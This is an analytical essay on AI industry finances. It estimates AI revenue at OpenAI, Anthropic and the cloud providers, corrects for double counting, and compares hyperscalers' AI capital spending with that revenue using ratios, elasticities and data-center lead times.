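OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). About $6.05 billion of this was cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers), $10.59 billion was for research and development, and most of the rest was for sales and marketing.

When a customer pays $1 toward a ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI records $1 of revenue. At the average rates for 2025, OpenAI then pays Microsoft 46 cents for serving customers, 81 cents for research and about 4 cents for other things, so Microsoft records about $1.32. The two companies' revenue adds up to about $2.32, although the customer paid only $1. OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, had to cover the 32 cents that Microsoft received beyond the customer's $1, as well as OpenAI's other costs.

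Some of that dollar may be counted a third time, because Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave. If Microsoft runs ChatGPT on those chips, CoreWeave also records revenue for the work. Dubach reports that Microsoft accounted for 67 percent of CoreWeave's $5.1 billion revenue in 2025.

Money can also flow the other way, with the customer paying the cloud company first. Anthropic sells many of its models through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Accountants call Anthropic's method gross and OpenAI's net. The choice depends mainly on which company controls the service the customer is buying.

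A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the net method would reduce the company's reported revenue by 6 to 10 percent. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). These figures suggest that cloud providers keep roughly 12 to 20 percent of each marketplace sale. For 2025, the net method would put Anthropic's revenue at $4.1 billion to $4.3 billion instead of $4.6 billion. This difference is much smaller than the error from mistaking a run rate for a year's revenue.

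Dubach tries to remove these overlaps from run rates for early 2026. He reduces Microsoft's $37 billion by about $11 billion to exclude its resale of OpenAI models, and Amazon's $15 billion by $7 billion to exclude sales of Anthropic's models. The OpenAI deduction may be too large. If OpenAI records only its share of those sales, much of the $11 billion was counted only once, in Microsoft's revenue.

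### Two totals that count each dollar once

One way to avoid double counting is to add up **payments by final customers**, the people and organizations that use AI rather than resell it. This total includes ChatGPT subscriptions, a bank's payments for Claude, and a retailer's payments to Azure for AI services, but not OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Because it counts only money from outside the AI industry, it is the right total for judging whether customers will eventually pay for the data centers.

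The other measure is the **revenue of computing owners**, what hyperscalers and neoclouds receive for AI services and for the use of their AI chips. It includes the rent that AI labs pay, even when the money came from investors, but excludes rent that one computing owner pays another. This measure is better for studying whether these companies raised their capital spending in response to income, because it counts the AI income they received. For example, Microsoft's revenue rises when OpenAI rents more computing from it, even if OpenAI has not gained subscribers.

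If the labs are the only customers that resell computing, a simple equation connects the totals:

*final customers' payments = computing owners' revenue − labs' computing bills + labs' revenue*

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing bills were larger than their combined revenue. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Adding OpenAI's payments to Microsoft brings the total to about $24.5 billion, against revenue of $17.7 billion. Computing owners therefore received about $7 billion more from the two labs than the labs received from customers.

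The $24.5 billion is an approximate measure of rent. Peterson notes that OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, and the payments to Microsoft probably include that share. OpenAI may also have paid other cloud companies, which would make the true figure higher.

The labs' accounts also provide a test of market forecasts. Dubach reproduces the detail behind the research firm Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion for AI spending in 2025. Gartner expected customers to spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models and $18.3 billion on cloud infrastructure built for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic alone exceeded both figures. The forecast was too low in the two categories closest to AI sales, though its total is far too broad to measure them.

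Surveys of customers can count the same spending twice. The $37 billion estimate for American businesses comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that surveyed 495 executives in November 2025. It includes about $19 billion for applications and $12.5 billion for direct access to models. Suppose a company pays $20 for a coding tool whose maker pays Anthropic $15 for the model behind it. The final customer has spent $20, but a survey that covers both companies could count $35. The $12.5 billion also looks high compared with the labs' accounts, which show that OpenAI and Anthropic earned $17.7 billion from all their customers worldwide, including the many individuals who subscribe to ChatGPT.

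The equation undercounts what final customers spend on the coding tool, because it includes the $15 that reaches Anthropic but not the $5 that the toolmaker keeps. A complete total would include both, but few of these toolmakers publish accounts.

### AI income that carries no label

Both totals leave out income that AI helps produce but companies record under other categories. Advertising is probably the largest example, since better recommendations help Meta and Google sell more ads. Together they sold close to $500 billion of advertising in 2025. If new AI systems raised that by 1 percent, the gain would be about $5 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue for the year.

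Meta can measure part of this gain by giving a new system to some users, keeping the old one for others, and comparing the results. But results from one company can't simply be added to another's. An advertiser with a fixed budget may move spending from YouTube to Instagram because Instagram's ads have improved. Meta would then measure a real gain, but the industry's total revenue would not change. The measurement also has no obvious starting point, because both companies used machine learning to rank ads long before ChatGPT.

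Leaving advertising out of AI revenue matters little for Microsoft, because most of its return on AI probably appears in sales it can label as AI revenue. But comparing Meta's spending with its labeled AI revenue would make it look as if the company were building for no income.

Software companies often add AI to products that people already buy. If a company adds an AI assistant to a $30 monthly plan and raises the price to $33, the revenue that depends on AI could range from $0, if customers would have paid the higher price anyway, to the full $33, if they would have left without the assistant. The $3 increase is a reasonable compromise, but companies rarely publish enough to calculate it. Menlo leaves out AI features inside existing software, while Gartner counts the full price of any smartphone with generative AI, which adds $298 billion to its total. Gartner analyst John Lovelock acknowledged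 that buyers mostly don't choose a device for its AI.

Internal use produces no sale. When Google's engineers write code with Gemini, the benefit appears as lower costs or better products. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If the $24.5 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic is roughly the price of that share, the other 70 to 80 percent would be worth about $60 billion to $100 billion a year. Some of that remaining computing went to paying cloud customers, some was in China, and the rest ran the hyperscalers' own products and research. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that unlabeled uses were at least comparable in size to AI sales.

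### Synergy's $50 billion a quarter

In September 2025 Synergy Research Group estimated that generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter to hyperscalers' revenue, on top of the growth their services already had. That is $200 billion a year, more than ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in 2025.

Synergy's estimate covers 20 companies and five kinds of service: search, social media, finished software, rented computing, and developer tools for building on it. Synergy gives little detail about its method, but its other figures allow a rough reconstruction. These services brought in $301 billion in the second quarter of 2025, after about two years of growth averaging 18 percent a year, which implies quarterly revenue of about $216 billion in mid-2023. If generative AI accounted for $50 billion of the 2025 figure, revenue without it would have been $251 billion, which implies growth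 of about 8 percent a year since mid-2023.

The estimate depends heavily on the 8 percent figure. Synergy also reports that revenue from these services had doubled since the first quarter of 2021, which implies growth of about 17 percent a year before mid-2023. If that pace had continued, revenue would have reached about $296 billion and generative AI would have added only $5 billion a quarter. If the services had instead grown 10 percent a year, the average growth rate of the companies' total revenue, the contribution would have been about $40 billion.

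The lower growth rate is defensible because the pandemic had raised spending on online advertising and cloud computing, and growth was much slower by early 2023. The average since 2021 therefore overstates where the trend was heading. But advertising would probably have recovered somewhat without generative AI, and price increases and ordinary cloud contracts also raised revenue. Synergy attributes all growth above its baseline to generative AI, much as the baseline method for capex counts all extra spending as AI spending.

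This is the main reason the estimate is so far above counts of direct sales, which come to roughly $11 billion a quarter for computing owners in 2025. The estimate includes advertising and bundled software, which direct counts omit, but also growth that may have had nothing to do with AI. It is more useful as a generous upper limit on indirect income than as a measure of sales. Synergy's narrower finding that revenue from cloud services specific to generative AI was growing by more than 150 percent a year is more credible because it is close to the growth rate of Azure's AI revenue.

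### A narrow and a broad series

The narrow series is the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers only part of what final customers paid, but most of it comes from audited accounts. The upper end of the 2023 range is estimated from OpenAI's $2 billion of recurring revenue, assuming that this revenue tripled during the year. The lower ends for 2024 and 2025 use the net method for Anthropic's cloud sales. The ranges don't include the part of OpenAI's sales through partners that OpenAI never recorded, so they understate the uncertainty about what customers paid.

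The broad series estimates the AI revenue of computing owners, using these components (in billions of dollars, rounded):

| Computing owner | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| Amazon | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Google and Oracle | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| CoreWeave, excluding sales to Microsoft | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 18 | 43 |

Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 assume steady growth between its run rates of about $5 billion in late 2023, $13 billion in late 2024 and $37 billion in early 2026. The 2023 estimate is well below the $5 billion year-end run rate because AI's contribution to Azure's growth doubled from 3 percentage points in the third quarter to 6 in the fourth. Amazon's figures are calculated back from $15 billion in early 2026, assuming that AI revenue at least doubled each year, as the company's references to triple-digit growth imply. The figures for Google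 and Oracle are the weakest, because they are assumptions chosen to fit Google's mention of "billions" and the growth of Oracle's cloud business. The true amounts could easily be 50% lower or higher.

The low end of the broad range leaves out Google and Oracle and assumes that Amazon's AI revenue tripled each year, which lowers the figures for earlier years. The high end uses larger figures for all three companies. It also assumes that Microsoft's AI run rate excludes what OpenAI pays for research computing, though Microsoft's announcements don't make this clear. This assumption adds $10.6 billion in 2025, about $4 billion in 2024 and about $1 billion in 2023. The 2023 and 2024 amounts are guesses based on OpenAI's business being smaller in those years.

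Counting the two labs' revenue instead of their computing bills changes the 2025 total from $43 billion to about $36 billion, which represents payments by final customers. If Microsoft's run rate excludes OpenAI's research computing, those payments total $47 billion. Neither series includes the value of AI that improves advertising, is bundled into other software or is used internally.

| AI revenue ($ billions, range in brackets) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
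|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.0 (1.0–1.3) | 4.1 (4.0–4.1) | 17.7 (17.2–17.7) |
| Broad: computing owners | 5 (3–8) | 18 (13–25) | 43 (32–60) |

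## How much spending rose for each rise in revenue

In 2025 the five hyperscalers spent about $7 on AI for every dollar that hyperscalers and neoclouds earned from it. The ratio was about the same in 2023 and 2024, so spending and this revenue grew at about the same rate. AI spending was 36 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 and 17 times in 2025, because their revenue grew faster than spending.

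### The three measures

Let *I* be AI capital spending in a year and *R* be AI revenue in the same year. Then:

*level ratio = I / R*

*marginal spending ratio = ΔI / ΔR*

*elasticity = Δ ln I / Δ ln R*

Here Δ means the change from one year to the next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms suit changes this large because a doubling and a halving are equal and opposite in logarithms but not in percentages.

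Between 2024 and 2025, the central estimate of AI capital spending rose from $125 billion to $300 billion. Revenue in the broad series, which covers the owners of computing, rose from $18 billion to $43 billion. The marginal spending ratio is therefore $175 billion divided by $25 billion, or 7.0. Spending and revenue both grew about 2.4-fold, so the elasticity is about 1.0. The table gives the same calculations for both periods, and for the narrow series, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

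| Measure | Period | Narrow revenue | Broad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ratio | 2023 | 36 | 7.2 |
| Level ratio | 2024 | 30 | 6.9 |
| Level ratio | 2025 | 17 | 7.0 |
| Marginal spending ratio | 2023–24 | 29 | 6.8 |
| Marginal spending ratio | 2024–25 | 13 | 7.0 |
| Elasticity | 2023–24 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Elasticity | 2024–25 | 0.60 | 1.01 |

The sevens in the last column are steady partly by luck. The central estimate uses chip purchases for 2023 and a baseline for later years, which exaggerates growth in 2024. Using chip purchases throughout, scaled up to include buildings, gives AI spending of $36 billion in 2023, $80 billion in 2024 and $184 billion in 2025. This lowers the broad elasticity for 2023–24 from 0.97 to 0.62. The elasticity for 2024–25 barely changes, at 0.96, so it is the more trustworthy figure.

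Using run rates instead of yearly revenue also raises the narrow elasticity for 2023–24 from 0.88 to 1.10, because the run rate grew less than revenue. According to You and Bye's figures, the two labs' combined run rate tripled during 2024, to $6.5 billion, while revenue for the whole year was four times that of 2023. The narrow elasticity for 2024–25 stays at about 0.6.

The marginal spending ratio is far more uncertain than the elasticity. For 2024–25, the low estimate of AI spending and the high estimate of broad revenue give about $2 of added spending per dollar of added revenue. The opposite combination gives about $11, but the elasticities for the two combinations are close, at 0.93 and 0.86. Overstating revenue by 40 percent in both years also overstates the increase by 40 percent, but it doesn't change the growth rate. The elasticity is badly wrong only when the percentage error changes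 from year to year.

### What happens when a baseline is subtracted

The elasticity depends on what counts as AI spending. In Wachter and Wachter's data, the five companies' total capex rose from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025. If, for illustration, AI revenue tripled over the same period, the elasticity of total capex would be ln(381/226) divided by ln 3, which is 0.52 divided by 1.10, or about 0.48.

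If $150 billion of each year's capex had nothing to do with AI, AI spending would go from $76 billion to $231 billion. It would also triple, so the elasticity would be about 1.0. That is double the previous figure because AI spending starts from a smaller base. The marginal spending ratio doesn't change, since the increase is still $155 billion.

Measured AI revenue grew 4.3-fold on the narrow series and 2.4-fold on the broad one, rather than tripling. The next table repeats the calculation for 2024–25 using these growth rates and several definitions of spending.

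| Spending, 2024 to 2025 ($ billions) | Growth | Elasticity if revenue tripled (assumed) | Narrow revenue | Broad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex, 226 to 381 | 1.7× | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Total capex with leases, calendar years, 262 to 451 | 1.7× | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 226 to 381, less $100 billion a year | 2.2× | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 226 to 381, less $150 billion a year | 3.0× | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
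| AI capex, low estimate, 53 to 120 | 2.3× | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| AI capex, central estimate, 125 to 300 | 2.4× | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| AI capex, high estimate, 185 to 400 | 2.2× | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The disagreement over total capex matters very little here because both totals in the table grew by about 70 percent, even though they differ by $70 billion in 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a rise from $241 billion to $416 billion, or 73 percent. How ordinary spending is treated matters much more.

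Subtracting $150 billion probably removes too much, because it leaves no AI spending in 2023. It also makes the 2023–24 elasticity impossible to calculate, because percentage growth from zero is undefined. The three AI estimates at the bottom of the table avoid this problem and give elasticities between about 0.5 and 1.0.

Physical capacity provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide installed 2.7 times as much AI computing in 2025 as in 2024. Some of that increase came from better chips, not higher spending. At OpenAI, computing power grew about fourfold a year while the electrical capacity of its data centers tripled, so each unit of power supported about a third more computing each year. If each dollar also bought a third more, which is only a guess, spending on AI computing would have doubled. The elasticity would then be about 0.5 on the narrow series and 0.8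 on the broad one.

A shift in what large internet companies buy is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, technical infrastructure such as servers, networking, power and cooling made up 61 percent of annualized capex in mid-2025, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Technical spending therefore grew by a factor about 11 percent larger than total capex did, which would add only about 0.1 to the elasticity in the tripling example. But technical spending includes equipment for ordinary cloud computing, so AI spending almost certainly grew faster than the category as a whole.

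### Large ratios with small elasticities

It may seem odd that spending could rise by $13 for each added dollar of revenue while the elasticity was only 0.60. The three measures are linked:

*elasticity ≈ marginal spending ratio / level ratio*

This is exact for very small changes and approximate for large ones. On the narrow series, the companies spent $30 per dollar of revenue in 2024. The next year, spending rose by $13 for each additional dollar of revenue, which brought the level ratio down from 30 to 17. An elasticity below one means that the level ratio is falling. When elasticity is exactly one, the ratio stays the same, as it did on the broad series, where spending can remain seven times revenue while both grow.

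Revenue remained far from covering the spending even as the ratio of spending to revenue fell. The gap between AI spending and the two labs' revenue widened from $121 billion in 2024 to $282 billion in 2025. If the elasticity stayed at 0.60, the labs' revenue would have to grow about 1,200-fold, to about $21 trillion a year, to equal AI capital spending. The elasticity won't stay constant for that long, but the calculation shows how slowly the two would converge if investors relied only on revenue growing faster than spending.

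### Growth from almost nothing

Elasticities are least reliable at the start of the boom, when revenue was tiny. OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose 36-fold, from $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, to about $1 billion in 2023, while the central estimate of AI spending rose from $11 billion to $36 billion. That gives an elasticity of 0.33, which seems to suggest that spending hardly responded to revenue.

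If OpenAI had earned $100 million in 2022 instead of $28 million, the elasticity would rise to 0.51, even though the extra $72 million is less than 1 percent of that year's AI spending and could not have much affected anyone's plans for building data centers. Measuring revenue growth within 2023 gives an elasticity of 0.58, because OpenAI's annualized revenue grew less than eightfold during the year, from a base of $210 million, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

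The problem persisted in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold and OpenAI's grew 3.5-fold. Comparing the same rise in AI spending with each lab's revenue growth gives an elasticity of 0.35 for Anthropic and 0.69 for OpenAI. Anthropic's elasticity is lower because the company started the year smaller, not because hyperscalers were half as responsive to its customers.

An elasticity from 2022–23 is a poor guide to later years. A new industry's revenue can grow tenfold by adding a few hundred million dollars, but the next tenfold increase requires adding billions, and the data centers to serve the additional customers are expensive.

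### Published comparisons with AI revenue

Commentators have mostly published ratios of total spending to total revenue, which are easy to calculate but mix different kinds of spending and different years. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were on pace to spend about $240 billion on capex that year, about 10 times their AI revenue. The $240 billion covered all of their capex, including Amazon's warehouses.

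Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in March 2026 that AI infrastructure spending was $12 per dollar of AI revenue. He divided the $575 billion of capex planned for 2026 by hyperscalers' AI revenue at the time, which works out at about $48 billion a year. When spending is rising by more than half each year, dividing the coming year's spending by current revenue gives a much higher ratio than using spending and revenue from the same year. His ratio is useful for estimating how much revenue must grow to justify the planned spending, but it is not comparable with the ratio of 7 for 2025.

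*AI Capex Arms Race* gives the estimate closest to that figure. It compares $40 billion to $60 billion of direct AI revenue in 2025 with roughly $300 billion of AI capex, which makes capex 5 to 7.5 times revenue. Adding indirect income would lower the ratio further. If hyperscalers' AI income had reached $50 billion a quarter by mid-2025, as Synergy Research Group estimated, their total capex of $127 billion that quarter would have been only 2.5 times as large. Synergy's estimate is an upper limit, so 2.5 is best treated as a lower limit for the ratio.

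### Comparisons with cloud and whole-company revenue

Cloud revenue is easier to measure than AI revenue because the companies report it every quarter. In *At Big Tech, Cloud Revenue Growth Is Catching Up to Capex*, Aaron Holmes of The Information found that capex at Microsoft, Google and Amazon grew far faster than their cloud revenue between 2023 and 2024, but that the gap narrowed sharply over the following year. Microsoft's capex in the latest 12 months was 38 percent higher than in the previous 12, while Azure's revenue was up 34 percent. At Google, capex rose 35 percent and cloud revenue 31 percent.

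Holmes's figures give a rough date for the article. Azure grew 34 percent in the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2025, according to ETCentric's *Driven by AI and Cloud, Microsoft Profit Exceeds $100 Billion*, and Microsoft filed its accounts for that year on July 30. The article must have appeared after that, and probably before Microsoft's next quarterly results in the autumn, which would have changed the 12-month figures.

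These growth rates imply an elasticity of about 1.1 at both companies. That is higher than most of the estimates based on AI revenue, because cloud revenue includes years of ordinary storage and database contracts, so it was already large and grew much more slowly than AI revenue. Microsoft's capex growth also depends on how capex is defined. The cash-flow line that Wachter and Wachter use rose 45 percent in the same fiscal year, which would put the elasticity at 1.3. In dollars, that line rose by $20 billion and Azure's revenue by about $19 billion, so Microsoft added only about $1 of capex for each added dollar of Azure revenue.

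Amazon's cloud revenue grew much more slowly than its capital spending. AWS took in $30.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, about 17.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Runtime. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose 59 percent in all of 2025.

The narrowing at Microsoft and Google didn't last either, and within months of Holmes's article spending was again growing much faster than cloud revenue. Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment was 61 percent higher in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, and Alphabet's capex for the full year rose 74 percent. Cloud revenue at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft grew by an average of 27 percent in the third quarter, according to S&P Global (2025).

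Company-wide revenue grew more slowly still, by an average of 16 percent at the three parent companies in the same quarter. At the 20 companies that Synergy Research Group tracks, capex grew 72 percent in the year to mid-2025. If their revenue grew at its recent average of 10 percent, the elasticity is 5.7, yet each added dollar of revenue went with only about 80 cents of added capex. This is because their revenue, at $720 billion in a single quarter, was much larger than their capex.

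The pattern is reversed for AI revenue, where the marginal spending ratio is high and the elasticity is at or below one. The AI figures measure how fast AI investment grows as AI sales grow, while the whole-company figures show that capex is taking a growing share of these companies' revenue. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, considers that share affordable. It was a little over 16 percent in the first half of 2025, and telephone companies typically spend 16 to 18 percent.

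The gap is smaller over longer periods. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* finds that capex at the five hyperscalers grew more than twice as fast as their total revenue from early 2021 to mid-2026, a period that includes the flat spending of 2023. Epoch AI compared capex with operating cash flow instead of revenue. It found that from the second quarter of 2023 to early 2026, cash capex grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. Dividing the logarithm of 1.70 by the logarithm of 1.23 gives an elasticity of 2.6.

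### Meta and the cloud sellers

If hyperscalers raised their capex because they were selling more AI, a company with no AI to sell should have raised it much less. Meta has almost no AI to sell, although its Meta Compute unit may soon start renting out computing (Shih 2026, *WSS*). The table compares Meta's spending with that of the other four, using Wachter and Wachter's figures.

| Company | Change in capex, 2024 | Change in capex, 2025 | 2025 capex as a multiple of 2023 |
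|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +57% | +59% | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | +63% | +74% | 2.8 |
| Microsoft (years to June) | +58% | +45% | 2.3 |
| Oracle (years to May) | −21% | +209% | 2.4 |
| The four cloud sellers together | +53% | +65% | 2.5 |
| Meta | +40% | +84% | 2.6 |

Over two years, Meta's capex grew by almost exactly the same multiple as that of the four cloud sellers. Moving Microsoft and Oracle to calendar years and adding leases raises the cloud sellers' multiple to about 2.8, slightly above Meta's. Meta's capex grew more slowly than theirs in 2024 and faster in 2025. Meta's direct AI sales can't explain the overall rise in its capex or the acceleration.

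Microsoft earned by far the most AI revenue of any hyperscaler, but its multiple is the lowest in the table, mostly because its figures are for fiscal years. In calendar years, its capex including leases rose 2.9-fold, from about $41 billion in 2023 to $118 billion in 2025. That was only slightly faster than the growth at Meta, which had almost no AI revenue.

Meta accounts for $33 billion of the $155 billion rise in the five companies' capex in 2025. Leaving it out lowers the marginal spending ratio for total capex, using broad revenue, from 6.2 to 4.9. The elasticity only falls from 0.60 to 0.58, because Meta's growth was so similar to the other four companies'. Whether to include Meta therefore matters more in a model that multiplies AI sales by a fixed dollar ratio than in one that uses the elasticity.

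Meta's AI spending is easier to explain by revenue if AI's contribution to advertising is counted. If two-thirds of Meta's 2025 capex was for AI, the same share as in the central estimate for all five companies, it spent about $48 billion on AI. The cloud sellers spent roughly $6 on AI per dollar of AI revenue, so Meta would have needed about $8 billion in extra revenue from AI to match them. Better ad recommendations could plausibly have produced that much, since it is less than 2 percent of Meta and Google's combined advertising revenue that year.

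A single company's elasticity can also be erratic. Oracle's capex fell by a fifth in its fiscal year 2024 and then tripled, while its cloud infrastructure revenue grew by about half in each of the two years to November 2025, so its elasticity was negative at first and then well above two. Oracle's spending comes in bursts because it builds for a few very large contracts.

The best-matched figures for a single company are Microsoft's for the first quarter of 2026, just after the period studied here. Its cash capex rose 84 percent from a year earlier, while its AI run rate rose 123 percent, to $37 billion. That gives an elasticity of 0.76 and a marginal spending ratio of about 2.8, even counting all of Microsoft's cash capex. The ratio is well below the group's, partly because it excludes new finance leases and partly because Microsoft sells so much AI.

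Adding more companies would not make these estimates much more precise. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used annual reports to score how deeply 510 large American companies had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025. They found no significant correlation between adoption and capex, and traced the technology sector's surge in spending to fewer than half a dozen companies over two years. Adopting AI is different from selling it, so their result doesn't contradict the elasticities above. But it means the evidence on AI revenue and capital spending comes from a handful of companies and two yearly changes, one of which starts from very little revenue.

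## Whether revenue or spending moved first

An elasticity describes how closely spending and revenue grew together, but it doesn't show whether one responded to the other. The order of events gives some evidence, because a company can respond to a forecast of future sales but not to the sales themselves until it makes them.

Whether revenue or spending moved first at the start of the boom depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or dollars. Revenue moved first in percentage terms, since OpenAI's revenue multiplied in 2023 while the hyperscalers' total capex stayed flat. But spending moved first in dollars. The hyperscalers bought about $24 billion of Nvidia chips that year, when hyperscalers and neoclouds together earned only about $5 billion from AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also dates the surge in AI chip sales to 2023. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has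 grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

In Alphabet's quarterly figures, spending also came before revenue. According to the NZ Herald, its capex almost doubled from $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $13 billion a year later. It was already $12 billion in the first quarter of 2024, so Alphabet probably ordered much of the equipment in 2023. Its AI sales to cloud customers came to only "billions" for the first half of 2024.

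### From the decision to the revenue

A data center project usually begins with a forecast of demand. The company finds land and a power supply, then orders chips while builders put up the shell. It pays for the chips around the time they arrive, but revenue starts only after technicians install the machines and customers begin to use them. Investors hear about most projects only through guidance, a company's forecast of its capital spending for the coming quarter or year.

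| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months |
| Building the shell of a data center | 18 to 24 months |
| Completing a data center that costs several billion dollars | 1 to 2 years |
| Completing a site that uses more than a gigawatt | 1 to 3 years |
| Fitting out a building once the roof is on | About 5 months |
| Waiting for power in the United States | 4 years on average |
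| Expanding an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives the times for shells and power, including the four-year average, which comes from the property firm JLL. The time for fitting out a building is a default that Epoch AI uses when it tracks construction by satellite, and the other estimates come from its analysis of lead times.

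Construction times vary widely between projects. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take four to five years. According to GlobeSt (2026), the large sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

Many of these sites open sooner than the average wait for power would suggest, because their builders can look for places with spare electricity or generate their own. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models where companies choose to build, finds that the time needed to get power matters more than any other factor.

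Lead times give an estimate of when companies decided on a given quarter's spending. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Suppose a company pays for hardware six months after ordering it and spreads its other payments evenly over 21 months of construction. Those other payments then come an average of 10.5 months after work starts. Weighting the two delays by cost gives an average of between seven and eight months.

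The central estimate of AI capital spending in 2025 is $300 billion, about seven times the AI revenue of computing owners that year. But companies decided on this spending seven to eight months earlier on average, when those owners had earned only about $25 billion from AI in the previous 12 months. Companies were therefore committing about $12 for each dollar of annual AI revenue they had at the time.

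The true delay is probably longer, because this calculation leaves out planning and the wait for power. In January 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the space and power then becoming available came from investments made over the previous three years (Microsoft, 2025).

Leases can further lengthen the delay between a decision and the recorded spending, because companies often sign them long before they begin. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's leases on sites that had not yet opened grew by more than $60 billion in the second half of 2025, with start dates as late as its 2031 fiscal year. Some of Microsoft's 2025 decisions will therefore not appear in its capex for years.

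### The reasons executives gave

Executives have good reason to tell investors on earnings calls that their spending is a response to strong demand, because shareholders worry about empty data centers. Their admissions that they were building ahead of demand are therefore more informative than their claims that customers were waiting.

Executives seldom gave existing sales as the main reason for AI capital spending. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came close in January 2025, when he described investment as a continuous cycle "governed by both revenue growth and capability growth." But he gave revenue as only one of two causes, alongside improvements in AI models.

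Microsoft cited signed contracts much more often as a reason for its spending. Hood said in January 2025 that the company based its server purchases on signs of demand, including its backlog. When an analyst asked her in October 2025 whether the industry was in a bubble, she replied, according to Microsoft's transcript, that the company had to build for business it had already booked, and that its chips would last about as long as the contracts they served. She went further in January 2026, telling investors that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful lives.

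Amazon more often cited shortages. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2024 that the company had more demand than it could meet, mainly because it was short of chips (SiliconANGLE, 2024). On a February 2025 call, he said power and motherboards were also constraints (MarketBeat, 2025). He also said Amazon must buy equipment before it can earn money from it, but does so only when it sees "significant signals of demand." By October 2025, Amazon planned to double its capacity by the end of 2027, and Jassy again said it was investing because it saw the demand, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

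A shortage is evidence of both present and expected demand. Customers Amazon turns away today are part of present demand, but a new building will mostly serve customers who arrive a year or two after construction starts, so the company still has to predict that the shortage will last.

In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai gave the clearest statement that spending ran ahead of revenue. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year if capex kept growing so fast. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." He reasoned that the infrastructure would last a long time and that Alphabet could use any excess in its other businesses.

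A little arithmetic shows how far this argument can take a company from its current sales. Let *p* be the probability that demand turns out to be high, *U* the loss from having built too little if it does, and *O* the loss from having built too much if it doesn't. Building is worthwhile when:

*p × U > (1 − p) × O*

If building too little would cost four times as much as building too much, the company should build whenever it thinks the chance of high demand is above 20 percent. Current revenue matters to the decision only if it changes the company's estimate of that chance. Pichai did not give figures for either loss, so nobody outside Alphabet can check whether building too little would really cost so much more.

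Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for Meta a week later. Fortune (2024) reports that he expected training the next Llama model to take almost ten times as much computing as the current one, and that he would rather build too early than too late because new infrastructure takes so long. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 Meta's finance chief forecast another similarly large increase in capex for 2026 to support its AI work and its existing business. Meta had almost no AI sales that could have prompted either plan.

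Competition makes waiting riskier. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't build may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs. The paper adds that such spending can protect a company's position and still earn a poor return.

### Backlog as a case in between

Whether spending followed demand depends heavily on whether signed contracts count as demand. The four hyperscalers that sell cloud computing told investors they had the following backlogs near the end of 2025:

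| Company | Backlog ($ billions) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December | 625 | 110% |
| Oracle, November | 523 | 438% |
| Amazon (AWS), December | 244 | 40% |
| Google Cloud, December | 240 | More than doubled |

These totals, which include ordinary cloud and software contracts as well as AI, come to about $1.6 trillion, compared with the roughly $43 billion that owners of AI computing earned from it in 2025. On paper, then, the companies had plenty of future revenue to justify their building.

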